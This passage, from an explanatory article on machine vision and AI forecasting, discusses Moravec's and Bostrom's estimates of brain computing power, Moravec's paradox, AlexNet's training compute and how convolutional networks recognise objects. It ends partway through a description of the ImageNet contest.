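# Vision as a requirement for human-level machine intelligence: object recognition, face recognition and the pace of AI progress

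## Why is seeing a separate requirement from computing power?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers work out from images what is in the world, where it is and what it is doing. Its tasks include naming the kind of object in a picture, such as a dog or a kettle (object recognition), recognising a particular person's face, and following events in a video. The field began in the 1960s in university laboratories where researchers wanted robots to see. In 1966 a group at MIT planned to build much of a visual system in one summer, but programs came near to human accuracy at naming objects in photographs only in the 2010s.

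The delay affects forecasts of when machines will match people in general. These forecasts have often started from processing power, the number of basic operations a computer performs per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took estimates of how many operations per second the human brain performs and extended the trend in computer speed to find the years in which the fastest machines would catch up. Such a calculation gives a date for the hardware but doesn't show whether anyone will know what program to run on it. For decades, nobody knew how to write a program that could look around a kitchen as well as a toddler does.

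### What a seeing machine needs

A seeing machine needs a sensor, enough processing power, and a method for getting from the sensor's output to a description of the world.

A sensor is a device, such as a camera, that turns light or another physical signal into numbers. A digital colour image is a grid of points called pixels, with three numbers at each point for the strength of the red, green and blue light. A video camera that takes 30 pictures a second at a modest 640 by 480 pixels produces nearly 28 million numbers every second.

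A processor has to handle those numbers. Older texts measure processing power in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that the computers in AI and robotics research stayed at about 1 MIPS for several decades. At one instruction per number, which allows little more than brightening the picture, a 1 MIPS machine would need 28 seconds to process one second of that video.

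The method turns the grid of numbers into a description such as "a grey cat is asleep on the left arm of the sofa". This step is called perception, which means working out from sensor data what is there. None of the numbers is labelled "cat", and a faster processor does not add the label. A program that mistakes a shadow for a stain makes the same mistake on a faster machine. More speed helps if someone has a procedure that improves with more computation, and for most of the field's history it was in doubt whether anyone did.

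### Why one image fits many scenes

The method is hard to find because an image does not contain enough information to settle what produced it. The simplest case is the shade of a surface. The light that reaches the camera from a patch of wall is the light falling on the patch multiplied by the share that the patch reflects:

light reaching the camera = light falling on the surface × share reflected

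If light of strength 100 falls on a dark grey patch that reflects 20% of it, a camera receives 20. If light of strength 25 falls on a nearly white patch that reflects 80% of it, the camera also receives 20. The camera records only the product, and no arithmetic can recover the two original numbers from it. The same is true of a whole image, since for any lighting, some arrangement of light and dark surfaces would have produced exactly that image. Yet people can usually tell white paper in shadow from grey card in sunshine.

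They can do so because real scenes have regularities. In 1971 Edwin Land and John McCann published a model called Retinex, which relies on the fact that paint and material usually change abruptly, at a boundary, while lighting usually changes gradually. Their procedure measures the change in brightness from each point to the next, discards the small changes as lighting, keeps the large ones as differences between surfaces, and adds those up into a picture of the surfaces alone. It works well on flat panels of coloured rectangles under uneven light. It fails on a painted cube, because the lighting also changes abruptly where a sunlit face meets a shaded one, and the procedure mistakes that edge for a change of paint. To tell the two kinds of edge apart, a program has to examine how edges meet at the corners, which means working out the cube's shape, one of the things it was supposed to find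 from the image.

Size and distance are hard to separate in the same way, since a toy car nearby and a real car far away can cast the same outline. *A Hierarchical Predictive Coding Model of Object Recognition in Natural Images* describes object recognition as an inverse problem, in which causes have to be inferred from their outcome. Computer graphics solves the easier forward problem, where the objects, lights and camera position determine one correct picture. Vision starts from the picture, which many combinations of objects and lights could have produced.

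Recognizing an object is hard partly because it yields an endless variety of images, depending on its distance and position, the lighting, the viewing angle and the background. According to *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, the chance that one object casts the same image on the retina twice is close to zero, even from one moment to the next. As a rough illustration, if a rigid mug had only ten possible settings for each of its horizontal position, vertical position, distance, three angles of rotation and two angles of lighting, it would produce 10 to the power of 8, or 100 million, different pictures. Changing the background or partly covering the mug would add more, and an object that bends, such as a cat, varies more still.

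A program cannot reliably recognise objects by looking them up in a table of stored pictures or by using a simple measure of how alike two pictures are. Two photographs of one person, lit from the left and from the right, can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two people in the same light. The program has to ignore large differences that are irrelevant, such as those caused by lighting, while noticing small ones that distinguish one object or person from another. People can tell what category an object belongs to about a tenth of a second after it appears. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, use the term "core object recognition" for this ability to recognise objects rapidly despite large variation in their appearance. They wrote that the brain's algorithm for doing this was still poorly understood, so engineers could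 not simply copy it.

### Hand-written rules and learning from examples

A programmer could try to make a computer recognise mugs by writing rules for what a mug looks like, such as two roughly vertical edges, an ellipse joining them at the top, and a loop at one side. These rules fail when the handle is at the back. The programmer can add rules for that view and for mugs seen from above, but the new rules also accept flowerpots. Retinex failed on the cube for a similar reason. Its rule worked for the scenes its designers had in mind but not for some others.

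A program can instead learn to recognise objects from examples. This is usually done with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. In outline, training starts with random numbers, so the network's first answer to an image of a mug is useless. A second procedure measures how far that answer was from the label "mug" that a person attached to the image. It then works out whether raising each number slightly would increase or reduce the error, and shifts every number a little in the direction that reduces it. The standard way to do this efficiently is called backpropagation. After many repetitions with many labelled images, researchers test the network on images that were not used in training, because a network that had only memorised its examples would fail on new ones.

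People choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but they don't write a rule about handles. The network's numbers come to encode whatever regularities separate mugs from flowerpots in the examples. This takes many examples and a lot of computation. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which regularities the network relies on, and some may be accidents of the photographs, such as a kitchen counter behind most of the mugs.

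AI researchers in general faced the same choice in the 1990s. The best-known attempt to write knowledge down by hand was Cyc, a huge collection of facts and rules that a team had been typing in since the 1980s. Bostrom doubted that this approach would lead to general intelligence and preferred machines that would learn as a child does, by interacting with people and things. He also thought that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand artificial neurons but scaled badly beyond that. He turned out to be wrong about backpropagation, since the far larger networks behind the advances of the 2010s learned by it.

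### Where Bostrom and Moravec placed the difficulty

According to Bostrom, a machine that imitates the way the brain works would need powerful hardware, suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture (the way the network is wired before it learns anything) and "a rich flux of sensory input". He thought sensory input was easy to provide "even with present technology", using video cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and perhaps robot limbs so that the system could also act, but he called the initial architecture "a more serious problem".

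Bostrom also thought that the architecture would not have to be specially built for seeing. Experimenters had rerouted the visual input of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to process touch when they read Braille. Bostrom inferred that much of the cortex starts out as general-purpose and acquires its specialised skills from the signals it receives. If so, a machine with a camera and the right general learning method would learn to see.

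Bostrom's remark about cameras concerns the supply of data, and he was plainly right about that. He was not claiming that vision is easy. Making sense of the data falls under other items on his list, "learning rules" and "architecture", which include the whole difficulty of perception without mentioning vision, so a reader looking for it could overlook it.

Moravec's doctoral project at Stanford was a robot that used a television camera to make its way through cluttered rooms, and he later ran the mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) disputed a belief he found among some AI researchers, that computers were already powerful enough for true intelligence and only unsolved conceptual problems remained. He granted that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous" for sensing. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw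 data every second, which he thought enough by itself to overwhelm the computers of the time. Programs that extract meaning from such data must repeatedly test thousands or millions of hypotheses against it, such as whether there is an edge at a given point, whether it is moving and which way it runs. From a calculation about the retina, he concluded that matching the whole brain would take about a million of the personal computers then on sale.

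Moravec, then, thought computing power was one of the things machine vision lacked, so the two requirements are not fully separate. Later events support him to a fair extent. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, writes that researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks) by the 1980s. Object recognition improved dramatically only around 2012. Narayanan's explanation is that the method needed graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and researchers had only recently thought of using them for AI. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) credits both more powerful computers and larger data sets, applied to work that a small group of researchers had kept up for decades.

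Faster chips alone would not give a machine vision. A modern graphics processor running a hand-written mug detector would still reject the mug with its handle at the back. Moravec didn't think speed was enough either. He expected a growing robot industry to develop perception step by step, much as evolution had, with the commercially successful designs surviving. Others thought the computers of the time were already powerful enough, and Moravec differed from them over whether a good method could have run on those machines. For vision, it seems that none could, or at least nobody found one that did.

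### Vision as an "AI-complete" problem

Other researchers called vision "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would amount to solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. The 1993 version of the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, lists as its first example of an AI-complete problem "The Vision Problem" (building a system that can see as well as a human). The entry says that such problems may look self-contained, but that every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. The 2003 version gives the same explanation with the year updated.

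Suppose a photograph shows a pan on a lit stove, its handle sticking out over the edge, and a small child reaching up. Object recognition is enough to name the pan, the stove and the child, but seeing that the child is about to get hurt also takes knowledge of heat, how pans tip, and what small children do. If human-level vision includes this kind of understanding, it includes a good deal of general intelligence.

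The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro made the claim more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the 1990s. He wrote that vision means interpreting images, and that if "interpreting" is taken broadly enough, it may require general intelligence, and doing it correctly implies having that intelligence. The claim depends mostly on how broadly "interpreting" is defined. Shapiro also listed natural language, learning and robotics among the AI-complete areas, so vision had no special standing and was one of several ways into the same problem.

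The term "AI-complete" is modelled on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation, which can mislead. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in a large, precisely defined class. Calling a problem AI-complete is a judgement based on repeated failure to solve it, with no comparable proof. For the narrow task of naming objects, that judgement was mistaken, since the networks of the 2010s came close to human accuracy but were very far from generally intelligent. Their success does not settle whether the broad version of the problem, with the child and the pan, is AI-complete.

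### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, is the best-known statement of the gap between seeing and other abilities. Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move about. More generally, the paradox is that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa.

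Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are poor at it in absolute terms. His later essay *The Universal Robot* explains why the imbalance went unnoticed. Sight seems commonplace because everybody has it, as do most animals, and people had no competitor at rational thought to reveal how weak they are at it. In *Ripples and Puddles* he compared calculation to ripples on a deep pool. A clerk adding a column of figures uses very little of the brain and has to suppress the rest, including its alertness to noises and smells. A few cogwheels can do the same addition because they leave out everything else the brain does. Vision uses much more of the brain and has no such shortcut.

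In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan disputes that Moravec's paradox is a general law, pointing out that nobody has tested it and that a fair test would need a sample of all tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers seldom discuss them. That leaves tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which make good research problems, and the reverse, which make good products. Looking only at these two groups makes human and machine difficulty appear inversely related, whether or not that is true of tasks in general.

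This is a strong objection to using the paradox for prediction, and vision is Narayanan's best example. People cited it as a typical hard problem for machines until the advances of 2012 and 2013. Moravec's sentence is still accurate as a description of 1988, when computers played good checkers but could not find their way around a nursery. The evolutionary explanation is harder to assess. It may explain why seeing feels effortless to people, but the time a skill took to evolve is weak evidence of how long engineers will need to reproduce it once they can train a network on examples.

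### What "human level" means

Moravec's sentence compares computers with adults at checkers and with a one-year-old at perception. The Jargon File's requirement that a system see "as well as a human" doesn't specify which human or which visual tasks. Claims about human-level vision mean little unless they specify both.

Researchers usually compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, and the choice of benchmark can decide the result. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, tested a deliberately crude model based on the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. By itself such a model should do badly at recognising real objects, but it beat the best recognition systems of the day on a standard benchmark of natural-looking photographs. They took this as a sign that the benchmark was at fault, because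 its pictures looked realistic but did not vary in the ways that make recognition hard. They then built a test that looked simpler but varied the position, size and pose of the objects in controlled ways. The crude model did poorly on it, which suggested that a high score on the first benchmark was very weak evidence of an ability to see.

The choice of people to compare against matters as much. Most adults can tell a dog from a cat but would do poorly at naming a hundred breeds, which a dog show judge does easily. A program that falls between the two is above or below human level depending on who takes the test. Conditions matter too, since a person who sees a picture for a tenth of a second makes mistakes that the same person wouldn't make if given a minute. Shapiro's standard is useful here, although he meant it for programs that model the human mind. He proposed putting the program in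 the same experimental situation as the people and checking whether its results fall within the range of human variability. He also wanted such programs to make mistakes where people do, but equal accuracy is enough for a forecast about what machines can do.

Whether a program recognizes faces as well as humans do depends on the task, the images and the people it is compared with. Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. Face identification means searching a collection of known faces for the person in a new image. A program could match untrained adults at verification with clear passport photographs and still do worse than professional face examiners on blurred pictures from a security camera.

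## How much computing power does human-level vision take?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take about a million personal computers. He based this on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Anatomists understood the retina well, and robot vision programs already did similar work, so he could use it to estimate how many computer instructions match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

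### The retina calculation

The retina sends its output to the brain along the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image. In Moravec's simplified account, the signals mark a difference in brightness between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion), so the retina makes about a million detections for every image. He estimated that it processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in a comparable video picture. The retina's work therefore comes to:

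1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

That is 1,000 MIPS, or 10⁹ instructions a second (a 1 followed by nine zeros). Moravec put the volume of the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, and multiplied again:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

The second result covers the whole brain, including language, planning and movement. Moravec gave no separate figure for vision. On his assumptions, that figure must lie between the two results, because vision includes the retina's work and is only part of what the brain does, but the second result is 100,000 times the first.

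The choice of ten images a second is a matter of judgement. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, explains that people stop distinguishing separate images at roughly that rate, though Moravec accepted that they can see flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would multiply both results by five.

Moravec offered chess as a check on the larger figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did as much chess work as an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of the brain figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth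 might have seemed just as plausible. Bostrom mentions a better check, a similar calculation for the early stages of hearing, which also came to about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

### What vision programs could do at each speed

Moravec also had thirty years of experience in computer vision to draw on. He listed what programs could do with live images at different speeds:

| Processing power | What a vision program could do |
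|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features, such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is an extrapolation. Programs that picked parts out of a bin took about an hour on a 10 MIPS computer, or 36 billion instructions, and a 10,000 MIPS machine would execute them in under four seconds. Moravec had no data beyond that point, and his figure for the brain is another 10,000 times higher.

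In Moravec's account, faster computers also made new kinds of program practical. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from finely handcrafted programs. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable settings, that learning procedures tuned the settings better than programmers could. Moravec saw the same shift in programs that read printed text. The good ones of the late 1980s ran on 10 MIPS machines and used handmade detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

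### Scaling up from the retina

Estimating the brain's computing power from the retina's means scaling up by a large factor, and the result depends on whether one scales by the number of neurons (nerve cells) or by volume. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s he first estimated 10¹² operations a second by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. For the 1998 version he kept the retina figure but scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

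In comments published with the 1998 essay, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to the use of volume. He thought the retina and the brain differed too much in structure and preferred to count neurons. The brain has perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹² to 10¹³. Sandberg wrote that this correction would raise Moravec's estimate, but it lowers it. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and materials. He therefore expected brains to get as much computation as possible out of each unit of volume, however many cells it held.

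Even the volume of the retina is in doubt. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's figures of 2,500 square millimetres and 0.16 millimetres, which give a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. At that volume, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's total falls to 4 × 10¹².

The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. Sandberg thought the cortex could have much more computing power because it is a dense three-dimensional network, whereas the retina is a flat sheet that has to be thin and transparent. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical but thought the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely because sight is so important and the retina has to be so thin, which would make his estimate for the brain too high. Or the need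 for transparency may have ruled out better designs, which would make it too low. Bostrom leaned towards the estimate being too high, because finding edges is a simple task that evolution has presumably optimised more than higher thought. None of them had a measurement of how much the cortex computes, so they could only argue about which explanation was more plausible.

### Comparing instructions with the work of neurons

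Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell. Such programs existed for the retina, at least for detecting edges and motion, but not for most of the brain.

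Estimates that count the brain's signals are higher. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits of information per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he treated as an upper bound. Sandberg grouped cortical neurons into columns of about 100, counted the signals between columns and got 10¹⁶. Moravec was not persuaded, writing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

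An example in Carlsmith's report supports him. Suppose someone who didn't know how a computer chip works tried to estimate its power by counting its transistors. The V100, a graphics processor, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. One operation per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10¹⁴. Counting neural signals could overstate the brain's useful work in the same way, though the example doesn't show by how much.

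Moravec may have erred in the other direction by underestimating what the retina does. Carlsmith notes that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't arrive, and adapt to very different levels of light. Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the signals that individual retinal cells send down the optic nerve. Carlsmith calculated that two such networks use roughly 10⁷ and 10⁸ operations a second for each cell, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000. At those rates, a million cells would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the retina alone, and the higher figure equals Moravec's estimate for the entire brain.

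The task of these networks is harder than that of Moravec's programs because they have to reproduce the cells' pulses, not just the edges and movements the pulses represent. The computation needed per cell also depends heavily on how many cells share one network. The less demanding of the two networks, which its designers trained on salamander retinas, needs about 2 × 10⁹ operations a second per cell if it serves around ten cells and 10⁷ if it serves 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower number and said he had no clear way to choose.

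He then scaled all three retina figures up to the brain by several yardsticks:

| Yardstick | Brain compared with retina | Brain total from Moravec's retina figure | Brain total from the neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Connections between neurons | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
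| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The totals range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, a factor of 100 million, and Carlsmith gave them little weight. He also looked at estimates based on the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight. Artificial networks can imitate some of what it does, but the rest is poorly understood. He took these estimates only as weak evidence that his preferred range was not much too low.

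Carlsmith's range comes from counting the brain's connections. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ is within the range, so it has held up reasonably well. But the range is so wide that computers doubling in speed every 18 months would take about 20 years to get from the bottom to the top.

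### The computer that passed the brain figure

Supercomputers reached 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005. Blue Gene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran at 136.8 trillion operations a second in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), an edition of a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. IBM then doubled the machine's size, and it reached 280.6 trillion in TOP500's *November 2005* (2005). eWeek's trade article *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* put Blue Gene/L at nearly three times the speed of the average human brain.

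In a postscript added to his paper in October 2005, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate and that no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence seemed to have occurred in recent years. Machine vision had not had one either, and object recognition changed abruptly only in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main contest by a wide margin.

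The comparison mixes two units, because Moravec counted instructions and TOP500 counts arithmetic operations. Programs use some instructions to fetch data and choose the next step, but on some chips one instruction performs several arithmetic operations, so either count can be several times the other. Blue Gene/L exceeded the brain figure by a factor of only 2.8, so it may not have passed that figure in instructions until somewhat later. The difference in units doesn't explain the delay before AlexNet, which required far less computing power than the brain figure.

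### What AlexNet cost to run and to train

AlexNet performs about 1.5 billion arithmetic operations to classify one photograph. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, list 0.77 billion, but they appear to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some counting tools do this and recommends counting two. At ten images a second, the rate Moravec used for the retina, the cost is:

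1.5 × 10⁹ operations × 10 images a second = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second

This is 15 times Moravec's figure for the retina and less than a six-thousandth of his figure for the brain. It is also close to the top of his scale for vision programs, where he expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in clutter. That was a good guess, although AlexNet only names what is in a photograph and does not locate it in three dimensions. In theory, Blue Gene/L could have run AlexNet on more than 180,000 photographs a second.

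Training costs far more than running, and OpenAI has estimated how much AlexNet's took. The network's designers reported that it trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Each card could perform at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that the program achieved a third of that:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

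A different calculation gives nearly the same number. The training went through 1.28 million images about 90 times. On each pass, producing an answer for an image took 1.5 billion operations, and working out the corrections took about 3 billion more. The total is 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

At its speed of November 2005, Blue Gene/L would have performed 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in about half an hour.

The half-hour estimate covers only the arithmetic, at a speed the machine reached on Linpack, a test program that solves large systems of equations and is well suited to supercomputers. Engadget's *IBM's Blue Gene/L* (2005) pointed out that Linpack ran on every processor, while other applications could make half of them unavailable, which would double the time to an hour. Dividing up the work would have been a harder problem. AlexNet's training adjusted the network after every 128 images, so each of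 Blue Gene/L's 131,072 processors would have handled about a thousandth of an image before they all had to exchange results. Moravec had a similar problem in 1992 with the Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot mapping program onto it, but communication delays kept him from ever getting more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

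Even if inefficiency had slowed Blue Gene/L to one per cent of its Linpack speed, it would still have trained AlexNet in about two days.

Moravec's retina calculation covers only the computation needed to run a finished visual system, not the computation needed to train it. Training AlexNet took as many operations as classifying about 330 million photographs. Carlsmith gives a larger ratio for ResNet-152, a later and more accurate network, which uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image and took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. Moravec foresaw that training would need more computing power than running the system, but not how much more. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to work through the training examples, after which the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. A forecast that counts only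 the computation needed to run a visual system will date the arrival of machine vision too early.

### Who had the computers

Vision researchers never had the use of Blue Gene/L, so it is not fair evidence that computing power hardly mattered. Moravec predicted in 1998 that supercomputers would pass his estimate of the brain's computing power within a decade but probably would not be used for AI, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars was worth more for physics calculations that nothing else could do. The Kurzweil Library's *World's Fastest Computer Gets Even Faster* (2005) reported that Blue Gene/L was used for work on the American nuclear stockpile.

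AI programs had only about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990 and, by Moravec's account, about 500 MIPS by 1998. If one instruction does one piece of arithmetic, a 1 MIPS computer would need 25 minutes to classify one photograph with AlexNet and nearly 16,000 years to train the network. At 500 MIPS, training would take 32 years. Someone who had thought of the complete design in 1990 could not have trained it to find out whether it worked. By 2012, two graphics cards made for video games were enough to train it. Each had about the peak speed of the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which Bostrom put at 1.5 trillion operations a second.

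The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's argument. If computing power sets the pace, he asked, why not dismiss most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest? Moravec answered with a model in which the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get human-level hardware in year 20. If only ten remain and share the whole budget, they get it in year 14, but Moravec did not believe ten people could do enough trial and error to use it. On this view, cheap computers matter more than fast ones because they let many people try things.

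Hanson also objected that many AI researchers had avoided image analysis and the other fields where Moravec saw progress keeping up with computer speed, because they thought a lack of computing power held those fields back. They chose fields that they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, where faster computers might help little. For vision, the training times above support Moravec.

They do so only partly, because the necessary computing power was available some years before anyone used it on photographs. Epoch AI lists two language models from June 2007 that took 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, both more than AlexNet, on 400 and 1,500 processors. A well-funded group could therefore have paid for AlexNet's training five years earlier, if it had known what network to train and had the data to train it.

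### The missing images and training methods

In 1998, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch reminded Moravec that speed was only one necessary condition. For AlexNet, we can say fairly exactly what else was necessary.

Training AlexNet required a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has about 60 million adjustable numbers. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a network of that size quickly memorises a small collection such as PASCAL VOC, which has about 10,000 images. ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 contest, supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, or one for every 50 adjustable numbers, compared with one for every 6,000 in PASCAL VOC. ImageNet did not exist in 2005, so a vision laboratory given half an hour on Blue Gene/L that year would have had no suitable collection to train on.

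The other requirement was a practical way to train large networks. Backpropagation was well known but worked poorly in networks with many layers. It passes corrections back from the output one layer at a time, multiplying them at each layer by the slope of the function that the artificial neurons apply to their input. That function was often an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. AlexNet has seven layers of neurons before its output. With this curve, even at its steepest, those layers would shrink a correction about 16,000-fold, and the first layers would barely learn unless strong connections made up for the loss.

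AlexNet's designers used a simpler function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 wherever the neuron is active, so it doesn't shrink the corrections that pass through it during training. The designers also switched off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples. Both techniques can run on slower computers, but it takes a faster one to find out that they work on a million photographs.

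Better methods kept reducing the computing power needed. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation required to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Hardware improving at the traditional rate would have made the same computation 11 times cheaper over that period. The most efficient network they tested, EfficientNet-b0, needed half as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet and 22 times fewer passes through the photographs. The factor of 44 depends somewhat on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the improvement would have been about 30-fold.

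If the factor of 44 is taken at face value, a researcher using the methods of 2019 on a 500 MIPS computer in 1998 could have trained a network as accurate as AlexNet in about nine months instead of 32 years, given enough memory and the training photographs. By that reckoning, the computers of 1998 were almost fast enough. But people found those methods by training a great many networks on much faster machines, and they probably would not have found them with one attempt every nine months.

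## Have machines matched people at recognising objects?

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, a type of program that researchers used to read handwritten digits in the 1980s. These networks became the dominant method for object recognition after 2012. They handle some of the variation in how an object looks by applying the same small detectors everywhere in the picture.

### How a convolutional network recognises an object

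Each detector, or filter, is a small grid of adjustable numbers that the network slides across the image. At every position, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a filter of 3 by 3 numbers has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch with a brightness of 20 on the left and 100 on the right, the sum is:

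3 × (100 − 20) = 240

The sum is 0 over a plain wall, where all nine pixels are equally bright. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges with the dark side on the left, and its results map where these edges are in the image.

Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces how many adjustable numbers a network needs. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that starts with 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Together, those filters contain 14,112 numbers. A single artificial neuron connected to every pixel of the network's 224 by 224 input image, in all three colours, would need 150,528. A shared filter tuned on edges in one corner of the training photographs also works in the other corners.

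The second layer's filters slide over the maps from the first layer. A filter that gives weight to a vertical edge and a horizontal edge in the same place responds to a corner. At several points the network also shrinks its maps by keeping only the largest number in each block of four. This makes the exact position of a feature matter less and lets later filters cover more of the picture. Deeper filters can respond to parts such as a wheel or an eye. The last layers combine these responses into one score for each category, and the network outputs the category with the highest score.

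Backpropagation sets the numbers in the filters, and He and colleagues observed that the first layer's filters mostly come to detect edges or texture. They also varied the photographs during training, cropping them at random places and sizes, mirroring half of them and altering the colours, so that the network had to give the same answer each time. This deals with some of the variation that makes recognition hard, but it cannot turn a photograph of a chair's front into one of its underside.

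### ImageNet and its contest

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Its creators gathered the photographs from search engines, then paid online workers to check them. Its yearly contest began in 2010, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which ranged from "lion" to "letter opener" and included around 120 breeds of dog. They then ran the programs on 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

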